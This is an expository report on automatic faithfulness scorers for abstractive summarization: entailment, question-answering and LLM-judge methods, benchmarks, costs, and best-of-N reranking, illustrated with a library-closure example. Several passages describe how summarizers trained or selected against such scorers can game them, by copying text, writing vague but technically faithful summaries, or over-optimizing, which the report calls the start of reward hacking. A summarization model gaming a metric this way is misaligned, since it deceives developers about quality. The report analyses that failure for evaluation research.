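# Using entailment and question-answering scores to make generated summaries more faithful

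## What is a faithful summary, and where can a scorer steer it?

Automatic summarization turns a document into a shorter text that keeps the main information. Extractive systems copy the most important sentences from the document. Abstractive systems write new sentences, which may rephrase the document or use words that never occur in it. Neural networks now do this fluently, but because they aren't limited to copying, they can also distort or invent facts, as Huang, Feng and colleagues describe in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021).

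A scorer automatically assigns a number to how well a source text supports its summary. Some scorers test whether the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. Others answer the same questions from each text and compare the answers. Researchers first built scorers to grade summarizers, then began using them to steer summarizers too. It is still unclear whether independent human readers would find higher-scoring summaries more faithful, or whether those summaries only fit the scorer better.

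### Supported by the source, or true in the world

A summary is faithful when its source supports everything in it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) defines a factually consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source entails. This report uses "faithful" and "factually consistent" interchangeably. Researchers use "hallucination" for content that the source contradicts or does not support.

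Take an invented notice from a local newspaper:

> Harwick library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take six weeks. The town hall, which stays open, will take returned books.

A summarizer might produce any of these candidates:

- **A:** Roof repairs will shut Harwick library for six weeks from 3 March.
- **B:** Roof repairs will shut Harwick town hall for six weeks from 3 March.
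- **C:** Roof repairs costing £200,000 will shut Harwick library for six weeks from 3 March.

Candidate A is faithful. Candidate B names the wrong building as closed, which contradicts the notice. Candidate C reports the notice correctly but adds a price that isn't in it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call an error like B's an intrinsic hallucination, because it misrepresents material from the source, and an addition like C's an extrinsic one. A recent survey by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), *Trust but Verify*, keeps the two terms but also counts omission as a failure of faithfulness. Under the stricter entailment definition, Candidate A is faithful even though it leaves out where to return books, so omission needs a separate check.

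Faithfulness is also separate from truth. Candidate C would still be unfaithful if the repairs did cost £200,000, and candidate A would still be faithful if the newspaper had misprinted the date. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives a real example. An article referred to "Mr Juncker", and the generated summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article.

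Estimates of how often such additions are true vary with the study and its method. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries from the summarization model BART. About 15.5% of the entities were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries from older systems and found that over 90% of the hallucinations were wrong even for the best system. The two results are closer than they look, because one false detail makes a whole summary count as wrong even if it also contains a true addition, and Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as factual only when all three annotators agreed. Both groups argue that correct background knowledge can improve a summary, which seems right as a point about editing. But a scorer that only compares a summary with its source cannot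 distinguish a true addition from a false one.

### How a summarizer writes

A neural summarizer produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the source *x* and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole summary *y* with *n* tokens is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

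A decoding method turns the probabilities into text. Suppose that after "Roof repairs will shut Harwick" the model gives "library" a probability of 0.5 and "town" 0.4. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so it continues with "library". Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial summaries at every step, so with *k* = 2 it could keep both continuations. It ends with a ranked list of finished summaries, and a system normally returns only the first. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "town" in about four runs out of ten. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.9.

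The product above does not measure whether the document supports the summary. Its probabilities come from maximum likelihood training, in which the model sees documents with human-written reference summaries and learns to give each reference token a higher probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. If the reference for the Harwick notice has "library", the objective penalizes probability on "town" just as it penalizes probability on "close" where the reference has "shut". The objective also treats every reference as correct, so when a reference contains details that the document lacks, training teaches the model to add such details.

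### Three datasets and their references

That last problem is severe in XSum, one of the standard datasets. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built it from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article opened with a professionally written introductory sentence, which they removed and used as the reference summary, keeping the rest as the source. This was an easy way to get a large set of one-sentence summaries. The summaries are also abstractive, in that 36% of their words do not occur in the article, against 17% in comparable CNN and Daily Mail data.

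But journalists don't write the introduction as a summary of the text below it. A journalist who has given someone's full name or the year in the opening sentence has little reason to repeat it, so removing that sentence may remove the fact from the article. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the references of 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as hallucinated. A single first name missing from the article is enough to count, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of BBC introductions are wrong. A model that imitates them well will still add information that the article doesn't contain. The four systems in the same study hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries.

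Bad references also distort evaluation. ROUGE, the traditional measure of summary quality, counts the word overlap between a summary and its reference. If the reference contains an unsupported detail, a summary that leaves it out gets a lower ROUGE score than one that repeats it. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) acknowledges this flaw in its own evaluation.

CNN/DailyMail has the opposite bias. Its references are bullet points from news articles, joined into one text, and they stay close to the article's wording. Human annotators in *FEQA* (2020) rated summaries from models trained on CNN/DailyMail as much more faithful than those from models trained on XSum. They also agreed with one another less on the XSum summaries, so errors in those summaries are harder to judge.

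The third dataset, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts and the short summaries their posters wrote. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They preferred it to CNN/DailyMail because copying sentences from the article works too well on news. Their labelers liked the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article better than the reference summary.

XSum, CNN/DailyMail and TL;DR are old datasets for this field, but they are still in use. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists XSum and CNN/DailyMail among the most common datasets for evaluating summaries. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses TL;DR for training. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, includes 1,250 items from XSum and 400 from CNN/DailyMail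 in which a model must decide whether an article supports a summary.

The dataset affects faithfulness more than the decoding method does, at least for a 2020-era model. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate BART summaries of 200 articles each from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum news datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, the workers found no factual error in 98% of the beam search summaries, 92.5% of the greedy ones and 81.5% of the nucleus samples. On XSum the figures were 43.5%, 45% and 32%. Random sampling clearly made the summaries less faithful on both datasets. Wan and colleagues claim that beam search is the most faithful method, and most of their automatic scores support this. But in the human ratings on XSum, greedy search had three more error-free summaries out of 200 than beam search, which is too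 small a difference to rank the two.

### Choosing an output or changing the model

Reranking applies a score after the summarizer has generated its candidates. The system scores candidates A, B and C against the notice and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model or the probability it gives each candidate. If the model produced only B and C, even a perfect scorer could not return A. The pool often contains a more faithful candidate than the model's first choice, at least as the scorers measure it. When Wan and colleagues widened the beam, the best faithfulness score among the candidates rose steadily, while the score of the beam's top candidate hardly moved.

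Researchers have also tried scoring earlier, during generation. For each possible next token, the system drafts the rest of the summary, scores the draft, and adds that score to the token's log probability. This still leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can reach summaries that ordinary beam search would have dropped, but it takes a lot of computing time.

A scorer can also change the summarizer itself through training. In reinforcement learning, the summarizer (now called the policy) writes a summary, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers this way, but their reward model predicted overall human preference, not faithfulness. A simpler method uses a reranking system's outputs as extra reference summaries for training a new model. Wan and colleagues did this on XSum. The new model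 needed only greedy search and took 0.47 seconds per summary instead of 0.77.

The speed is welcome, but the larger difference is that selection can only return texts the original model wrote, while repeated training has no such limit. Wan and colleagues ran five rounds, using each trained model's summaries as references for the next. Between the first round and the fifth, all four of their automatic faithfulness scores improved, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.6 to 33.6. The drop could be harmless, given what XSum references are like. It could also mean that the summaries had become worse in ways the four scores don't measure, which is how reward hacking begins. The study's human ratings cover the decoding methods but not the trained models, so they can't show which explanation is right.

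### Faithful and useless

Consider two more summaries of the Harwick notice:

- **D:** The town hall, which stays open, will take returned books.
- **E:** Repairs are planned.

D and E are both faithful. An entailment scorer should rate them as highly as candidate A, and probably higher, because D is a sentence from the source and E contains almost nothing that could be wrong. But both omit that the library is closing. Maynez and colleagues warned that entailment scores are easy to game in this way, because a document always entails its own first sentence.

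Two measures of copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*. Their procedure moves through the summary from left to right and, at each position, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the source. Call each run a fragment *f*, with |*f*| words, and let |*S*| be the number of words in the summary. Then:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

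Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the length of the fragment that an average word belongs to, where a new word counts as zero, so it rises quickly when a summary lifts whole sentences. For the five Harwick summaries, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the values are:

| Summary | Faithful? | Words | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | yes | 12 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
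| B (wrong building) | no | 13 | 0.85 | 1.46 |
| C (added price) | no | 14 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| D (copied sentence) | yes | 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| E (vague) | yes | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Density exposes D at once. E looks admirably abstractive on both measures, and only its length gives it away. Candidate B has slightly higher coverage than the correct candidate A, which illustrates a caution from Grusky and colleagues: source words in a new order can convey something the source does not. Coverage measures copying and cannot stand in for faithfulness. (Confusingly, Stiennon and colleagues use "coverage" for how much of the important information a summary includes. D and E would do badly on that, but it takes a human rating to find out.)

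Copying also raises faithfulness ratings on real data. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, into four parts by how much the headlines copied from their articles, and trained a BART model on each part without any special training for faithfulness. The model trained on the headlines that copied least had a coverage of 50%, and annotators judged its outputs faithful 72% of the time. The model trained on the headlines that copied most had a coverage of 87%, and annotators judged its outputs faithful 89% of the time. Automatic scores also rose with coverage.

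A method can raise a summarizer's faithfulness rating by many points just by making it copy more. Ladhak and colleagues therefore propose comparing each method with an ordinary model that copies as much. One method they tested, Loss Truncation, drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability. It raised the faithfulness rating on Gigaword from 83.3% to 87.2%, but copying, measured as coverage, also rose from 76.1% to 79.6%, and an ordinary model that copied that much would have been rated higher.

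Length needs the same control. A faithfulness scorer tends to give short summaries higher scores because longer ones have more room for errors, but people comparing summaries often prefer longer ones because they contain more information. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences learned to write longer summaries, and length differences explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over ordinary supervised training.

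## How do the scorers judge a summary?

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities that add up to one: entailment, contradiction, and "neutral", which means the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. To score a summary, a system enters the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score. For the Harwick notice, a good model should give candidate A a high probability of entailment. It should classify candidate B (wrong building) as a contradiction and candidate C (added price) as neutral, so both would get low scores.

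An entailment model can misjudge a summary when it is given the whole document and the whole summary at once, even if both are short. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. Given both full texts, the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Entailment datasets consist mostly of pairs of single sentences, so models trained on them see few whole documents. In pilot experiments, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

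### Sentences, chunks and claims

Laban and colleagues therefore ran the model on every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence. For the same example, the probabilities of entailment were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
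| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The scorer keeps the highest value in each column, which comes from the document sentence that best supports that summary sentence. It then has to combine the columns into one number. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, two obvious ways are:

$$e_j=\max_i E_{ij}\qquad\quad \text{mean}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_j\qquad\quad \text{minimum}=\min_j e_j$$

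Here the column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.67 and their minimum is 0.04.

The minimum fits the definition of faithfulness better, since one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The longer the summary, the less one such sentence lowers the mean. For example, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89. Yet on Laban and colleagues' benchmark, six datasets of news summaries with human labels, the mean reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful summaries that a scorer accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing gets 50%.) The minimum probably did worse because the scores are noisy, and a single mistaken low probability gives the whole summary a low score, however good the rest is.

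When a system picks among candidates, the two formulas can select different summaries. Suppose a rival summary in the example above had three column maxima of 0.60. Using the mean, the summary with the false sentence would still rank higher, by 0.67 to 0.60, but using the minimum, the rival would rank higher by a wide margin. Laban and colleagues also trained a small layer that uses all the values in a column instead of only the highest, which raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%.

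The benefit of splitting the texts depends on the entailment model's training data. With a model trained on MNLI, a standard dataset of sentence pairs, splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. When the training data also included VitaminC, a newer fact-verification dataset, the model reached 72.1% with or without splitting. Splitting seems to have corrected a mismatch between training on sentence pairs and scoring longer texts, and better training data corrected much of it too.

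A single source sentence is also sometimes too small a unit for comparison, because a summary sentence may merge two source sentences, neither of which entails it alone. AlignScore, a scorer from 2023, uses larger pieces. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares each summary sentence with every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. Its developers trained the underlying model on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, only one of which is entailment.

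AlignScore was still unreliable on small details despite all that training data. Given a source about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, it scored a claim that misspelled her name as "Mari Louze" at 0.97. Given a source that put a mountain range at "about 2,000 ft", it scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim with "2000 ft" at 0.02. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi cleaned the training data, kept about a tenth of it, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a different base model on it. Their version beat AlignScore on average in all four of their benchmarks.

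A summary sentence can also contain several facts, only one of which is wrong. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a model summarized an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed about labor but agreed with the airlines about the weather. To catch the error, a checker has to separate the facts in the sentence and combine remarks from different parts of the interview.

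MiniCheck builds training data for this skill. It breaks a claim into facts and, for each fact, has GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gives a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. MiniCheck trains a 770-million-parameter model on 14,000 synthetic examples of this and a related kind, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The model checks a whole summary sentence against the source in one step.

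Another option is to split the summary into single facts before checking anything. In *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024), a language model first rewrites the summary as a list of short claims. The scorer compares each claim *c* with passages *p* of the source and takes the best result:

$$\text{score}(c)=\max_p\,\big[P_{\text{entail}}(p,c)-P_{\text{contradict}}(p,c)\big]$$

The scorer first compares each claim with single sentences from the source document, replacing expressions such as "the 24-years-old player" with the name they refer to. If the claim's score stays below 0.8, the scorer compares it with passages of five sentences and then with the whole document. The summary's score is the mean of its claims' scores.

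Taking the maximum removes most of the penalty that the subtraction is meant to give contradictions. For example, the notice's last sentence contradicts the claim "The town hall will close" and would score close to −1, but the other two sentences are neutral and would score close to 0, so the maximum is about 0. A contradicted claim therefore scores about the same as one that the source never mentions.

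Scirè and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured balanced accuracy on summaries from then state-of-the-art summarizers. Comparing sentences with sentences gave 55.9%. Splitting the summary into claims raised this to 58.8%, resolving references to 61.5%, and using longer source passages to 71.6%, so most of the gain came from giving the model more of the source. Splitting adds little accuracy and is useful mainly for showing which fact is wrong. *MiniCheck* found that it changed GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and that of seven smaller scorers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, while requiring two to four times as much computation.

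### Questions and answers

The question-answering route never compares the two texts directly. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a scorer called QAGS, which works as follows:

1. Software marks names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A question-generation model writes questions that these phrases would answer. QAGS generates 100, drops duplicates, very short questions and those for which the answering model finds no answer, and keeps the 20 most probable.
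3. A question-answering model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, by copying a span of text or returning "unanswerable".
4. The scorer compares each pair of answers by their shared words and averages the results.

The comparison uses F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many words of the first answer occur in the second, and how many of the second occur in the first. With *K* questions, and $a_k^{\text{sum}}$ and $a_k^{\text{src}}$ as the answers to question *k*, the score is:

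$$\text{QAGS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{F1}\big(a_k^{\text{sum}},\,a_k^{\text{src}}\big)$$

Here are three questions that a model might generate from candidate B:

| Question | Answer from candidate B | Answer from the notice | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the repairs shut? | Harwick town hall | Harwick library | 0.40 |
| How long will the repairs take? | six weeks | six weeks | 1.00 |
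| When will the closure start? | 3 March | 3 March | 1.00 |

The mean is 0.80, a high score for a summary that names the wrong building as the one closing. The wrong answer still scores 0.40 because it shares the word "Harwick" with the correct one. The mean also depends on how the questions are worded. If the last two were "How long will the town hall stay shut?" and "When will the town hall shut?", the notice would contain no answer to either, both F1 values would fall to zero, and the mean would drop to 0.13 for the same summary.

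Asking more questions reduces some of this luck. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the correlation between QAGS scores and human judgments was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. A separate weakness is that the model copies its answers from the text, so a correct paraphrase such as "a month and a half" for "six weeks" would count as a mismatch when the answers are compared.

QAGS and FEQA, a related scorer from 2020, generate their questions from the summary. These questions test whether the source supports what the summary contains, but they cannot detect omissions. For example, candidate E, "Repairs are planned", leads to a question like "What is planned?", which has the same answer in the notice. Questions generated from the source test coverage. "When will the library close?" can be answered from the notice but not from candidate E.

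QuestEval (2021) generates both sets of questions and combines the results in one score. This works as a general measure of summary quality, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of faithfulness, because a low score can mean that the summary invented something or left something out. QAFactEval, a later scorer, follows the same stages as QAGS, from choosing answers to comparing them, and has mostly done better than QuestEval in later tests.

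### LLM judges and trained detectors

A large language model can do all of this in one step. The user gives it the source and the claim and asks whether the source supports the claim, or asks for a rating, say from 0 to 100. In early tests by Scirè and colleagues, four such prompts for GPT-3.5 reached balanced accuracies of 54% to 60% on summaries from state-of-the-art systems, not far above guessing. The prompt that made the model reason step by step did worst. GPT-4 did much better in *MiniCheck*'s tests a few months later, though on a different mix of data.

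Trained detectors such as MiniCheck try to get the same quality from a smaller model. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) adds a written explanation to the verdict. Si and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, produce reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for existing training examples. They threw out examples with a wrong verdict and those whose explanation did not make the correct label more probable for the smaller model they planned to train. They then trained that model, which has eight billion parameters, on the remaining examples.

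FaithLens then went through reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for a correct verdict, correct formatting and the explanation. The explanation received its reward if an untrained model of the same size reached the correct verdict after reading it. This favors explanations that convince a weaker model, a reasonable stand-in for clarity, but it doesn't guarantee that they describe how FaithLens reached its own verdict. In a human comparison on 120 examples, raters found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. They found GPT-4o's more readable slightly more often than FaithLens's.

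### What a score costs, and whether it locates the error

*MiniCheck* and *FaithLens* both report what it cost to run their test sets, counting rented hardware at $0.80 per GPU hour for the smaller models and provider fees for the large ones. Treating each sentence as one claim, their figures give these rough costs for scoring 1,000 three-sentence summaries:

| Scorer | Cost | What it shows about an error |
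|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | $0.05 | one overall score |
| MiniCheck (770M) | $0.06 | the sentence, but not the part of it |
| SummaC | $0.20 | the sentence, in the untrained version |
| FaithLens | $0.25 | a written explanation |
| QAFactEval | $0.43 | the question and the two answers |
| GPT-4 (2024) | $25 | an explanation, if the prompt asks for one |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | $38 | an explanation, if the prompt asks for one |

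The two studies used different documents, so small differences in the table mean little. The roughly hundredfold gap between the small models and the general-purpose ones is real, and it matters more when a system scores many candidates for every source or scores every output during training. Speed also matters in those cases. On a single GPU, Laban and colleagues processed about 430 news articles per minute with their own scorers, 34 with FEQA and 23 with QuestEval.

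FENICE locates errors most precisely, because it lists every claim in the summary next to the source passage that best supports it. Question-answering scorers are almost as precise. In Wang, Cho and Lewis's example, a rugby report said Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but the summary credited that try to Kevin Sinfield. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets a different answer from each text, so an editor can see exactly what to fix.

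### Agreement with human labels

In their original study, Wang, Cho and Lewis found that QAGS agreed with human judgments far better than word overlap did. On CNN/DailyMail, its correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the best overlap measure. On XSum, its correlation was only 0.17, even though they had put the missing first sentence back into each article to make the task fairer.

A larger comparison a year later was less favorable. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected human labels for 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of model and dataset. They noticed that a scorer that gives XSum summaries lower scores will correlate with the human labels, because those summaries contain more errors, even if it doesn't score good XSum summaries above bad ones. To measure only the agreement within each group,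 they used partial correlations, which remove the differences between systems and datasets.

The remaining correlations were small. FEQA's was 0.00 and QAGS's was 0.06, both below the 0.14 of ROUGE-1, the word-overlap measure they were meant to improve on. FactCC, the entailment classifier that Kryściński and colleagues trained on artificially corrupted summaries, reached 0.20. The entailment scorers did better on CNN/DailyMail, where FactCC's correlation was 0.36, than on XSum, where it was 0.07.

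QAGS fell from 0.55 to 0.13 on the same dataset, CNN/DailyMail, apparently because newer summarizers made errors that were harder for it to detect. The original study used summaries from a single older system without pretraining, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that QAGS worked better on such systems than on pretrained ones like BART. Because the original study used only one system there, the correction for differences between systems can't explain the drop.

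These correlations are now of historical interest, since newer scorers have replaced most of the ones in the study. The usual test today is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced. It combines ten datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim, and most of the claims come from language models. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 75.3%, MiniCheck 74.7%, AlignScore 70.4%, the untrained version of SummaC 67.9% and QAFactEval 66.5%. SummaC's trained version scored only 62.1%, although it had beaten the untrained one on SummaC's own benchmark. LLM-AggreFact fixes a single pass mark in advance, which is closer to real use than the earlier benchmark's separate pass mark for each dataset.

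Si and colleagues repeated the comparison in late 2025 with newer models, a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and one additional dataset. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones, so the numbers don't line up with the 2024 percentages:

| Scorer | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 86.4 |
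| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 86.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 70.0 | 72.7 | 80.7 |
| AlignScore | 45.7 | 68.0 | 75.6 |

FaithLens scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.2 in its developers' own test, a lead too small to support Si and colleagues' claim that it is better. The more interesting result is that FaithLens, with only eight billion parameters, performs about as well for less than a hundredth of the price. Both score well above AlignScore, which many studies of summarization have used.

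The averages somewhat overstate how well the scorers judge summaries. All six do worse on XSum summaries than on the twelve datasets together. Cleaning the data probably raised the averages too, because 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, and ambiguous cases are hard for any scorer. Long sources are also difficult. When Scirè and colleagues had experts label summaries of stories averaging nearly 12,000 tokens, FENICE reached a balanced accuracy of 66.2% and AlignScore 61.3%.

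All these tests measure whether a scorer puts a text on the correct side of a pass mark. Choosing among candidates requires ranking several summaries of the same source correctly, and a scorer can be good at one task and poor at the other. FaithLens, for instance, returns only "faithful" or "hallucinated", so its verdicts don't help choose between two candidates that both pass.

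## Does choosing the best-scored candidate work?

Reranking, also called best-of-N selection, generates *N* candidates for a source *x*, gives each candidate *y* a score *s*(*x*, *y*), and returns the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\,\in\,\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} s(x,y)$$

The method can be used with any scorer. Some systems score a candidate by its agreement with the other samples, but the systems covered here compare it with the source. Success depends on how often at least one candidate is faithful and how often the scorer gives an unfaithful one a higher score.

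### A worked example

Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of being faithful. The scorer passes 90% of faithful candidates and 30% of unfaithful ones, and all errors are independent. The system returns a candidate that passes if there is one, and otherwise any candidate. The probability that a single candidate passes is:

$$0.30\times0.90+0.70\times0.30=0.27+0.21=0.48$$

With four candidates, the probability that all of them fail is 0.52⁴, or 0.073, so the returned text passes 92.7% of the time. But a candidate that passes is faithful with a probability of only 0.27/0.48, or 0.5625, and one that fails is faithful with a probability of 0.03/0.52, or 0.058. The probability that the returned text is faithful is therefore:

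$$0.927\times0.5625+0.073\times0.058=0.526$$

The same calculation for other pool sizes gives:

| Candidates | Pool contains a faithful one | Returned text passes | Returned text is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 73.0% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 92.7% | 52.6% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 99.5% | 56.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 56.2% |

Reranking helps a lot here, but the pass rate makes it look much better than it is. With four candidates, almost half the returned summaries are still unfaithful, but a developer who checked only the scorer's verdicts would think the problem was nearly solved.

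The last column cannot exceed 56.25% at any pool size, because only 56.25% of the texts that pass are faithful. Only a better scorer can raise this ceiling, and passing fewer unfaithful texts would help most. Passing 10% of unfaithful texts instead of 30% would raise the ceiling to 79%, while passing all faithful texts instead of 90% would raise it only to 59%.

### When candidates share their errors

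Real candidates are not independent, because one model generates them all from the same source, and neighboring candidates in a beam often differ by only a few words. If the model gets something in the source wrong, most of the candidates may contain the same mistake.

In the extreme case, all candidates are faithful for 30% of documents and none are for the other 70%. The returned summary is then faithful 30% of the time, however many candidates there are. But with the same scorer, the pass rate rises from 48% with one candidate to 83% with four, because the scorer has four chances to pass an unfaithful summary by mistake.

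The scorer's mistakes can also be correlated across candidates. If it misses a certain kind of error, it will probably miss that error in every candidate that contains it. Adding candidates then helps little for the affected documents, though the average over all documents may not fall, since the scorer may catch other errors just as consistently.

Most systems return the candidate with the highest score, not just any candidate that passes. A larger pool is more likely to include an unfaithful candidate with a mistakenly high score, so beyond some point adding candidates can make the result worse. This effect is known as over-optimization.

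### The first human test

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested reranking with five entailment models of the time. To score a summary, they took the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averaged these, as Laban and colleagues later did.

One study took five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles from a 2018 summarizer whose beam search favors varied candidates. Crowdworkers labeled all 1,000 summaries as correct or incorrect. Only 107 articles had both a correct and an incorrect candidate. In a separate test, 26% of the summarizer's top choices were incorrect. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 155 articles would have had both. The candidates therefore seem to share errors, even with a search designed for variety.

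Falke and colleagues ran two tests on this data. One used 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence about the same source sentence, and counted how often a model gave the correct one a higher probability. The other reranked the five candidates for each of the 107 articles:

| Ranked by | Correct choice in 373 pairs | Incorrect summary ranked first, 107 articles |
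|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Summarizer's own order | not tested | 42.1% |
| Decomposable attention | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| InferSent | 58.7% | 38.3% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 62.7% | 45.8% |
| BERT | 64.1% | 28.0% |
| ESIM | 67.6% | 39.3% |
| People | 83.9% | not tested |

Reranking with two of the five models gave worse summaries than keeping the summarizer's own order. BERT was clearly the best reranker, replacing 25 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 10 correct ones with incorrect ones. Still, 30 of the 107 articles got an incorrect summary, although each had a correct candidate.

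Results on the pair test were a poor guide to reranking. ESIM did best on pairs, but reranking with it gave a net improvement on only three articles. InferSent was barely above chance on pairs but came second at reranking. Errors can add up differently in reranking because a whole summary has several sentences and has to be compared with more than one other candidate.

For the final test, Falke and colleagues used ESIM to rerank all 100 candidates in the beam for each of 100 new articles, and crowdworkers judged the results. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, as reranking improved 11 summaries and made 14 worse. A difference of three articles could easily be chance, but there is no sign that reranking helped. They did not have the BERT model, their best reranker, available for this test, so they never tried it on a full beam.

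In one example, a news article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection the day after his death. An incorrect candidate claimed that the house was built for inspection. All five models gave that claim an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT rated the correct alternative higher, at 99% versus 96%. The false sentence consists almost entirely of words from the source, and entailment models of that period relied heavily on shared words.

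Wang and colleagues later ran their question-answering scorer, QAGS, on the same 373 pairs. It chose correctly 72.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the entailment classifier FactCC and 67.6% for ESIM. The lead over FactCC is about eight pairs, too few to establish that question answering works better than entailment. They describe the test as reranking, but they did not use QAGS to rerank beams, and the ESIM result is a good reason not to assume that QAGS's lead would carry over to beam reranking.

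### Checking only the numbers

A scorer might do better if it looks for just one kind of error, such as wrong numbers, which readers rarely notice unless they are absurd. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) introduces HERMAN, a reranker that checks quantities: dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements and other numbers.

HERMAN is trained on XSum reference summaries. Each original reference counts as "verified", and replacing one of its quantities with another of the same type from the article, such as one date with another, produces an "unverified" version. The trained model labels each quantity and estimates the probability that the whole summary is verified. The more successful version of HERMAN uses this probability to rank the summaries in the beam.

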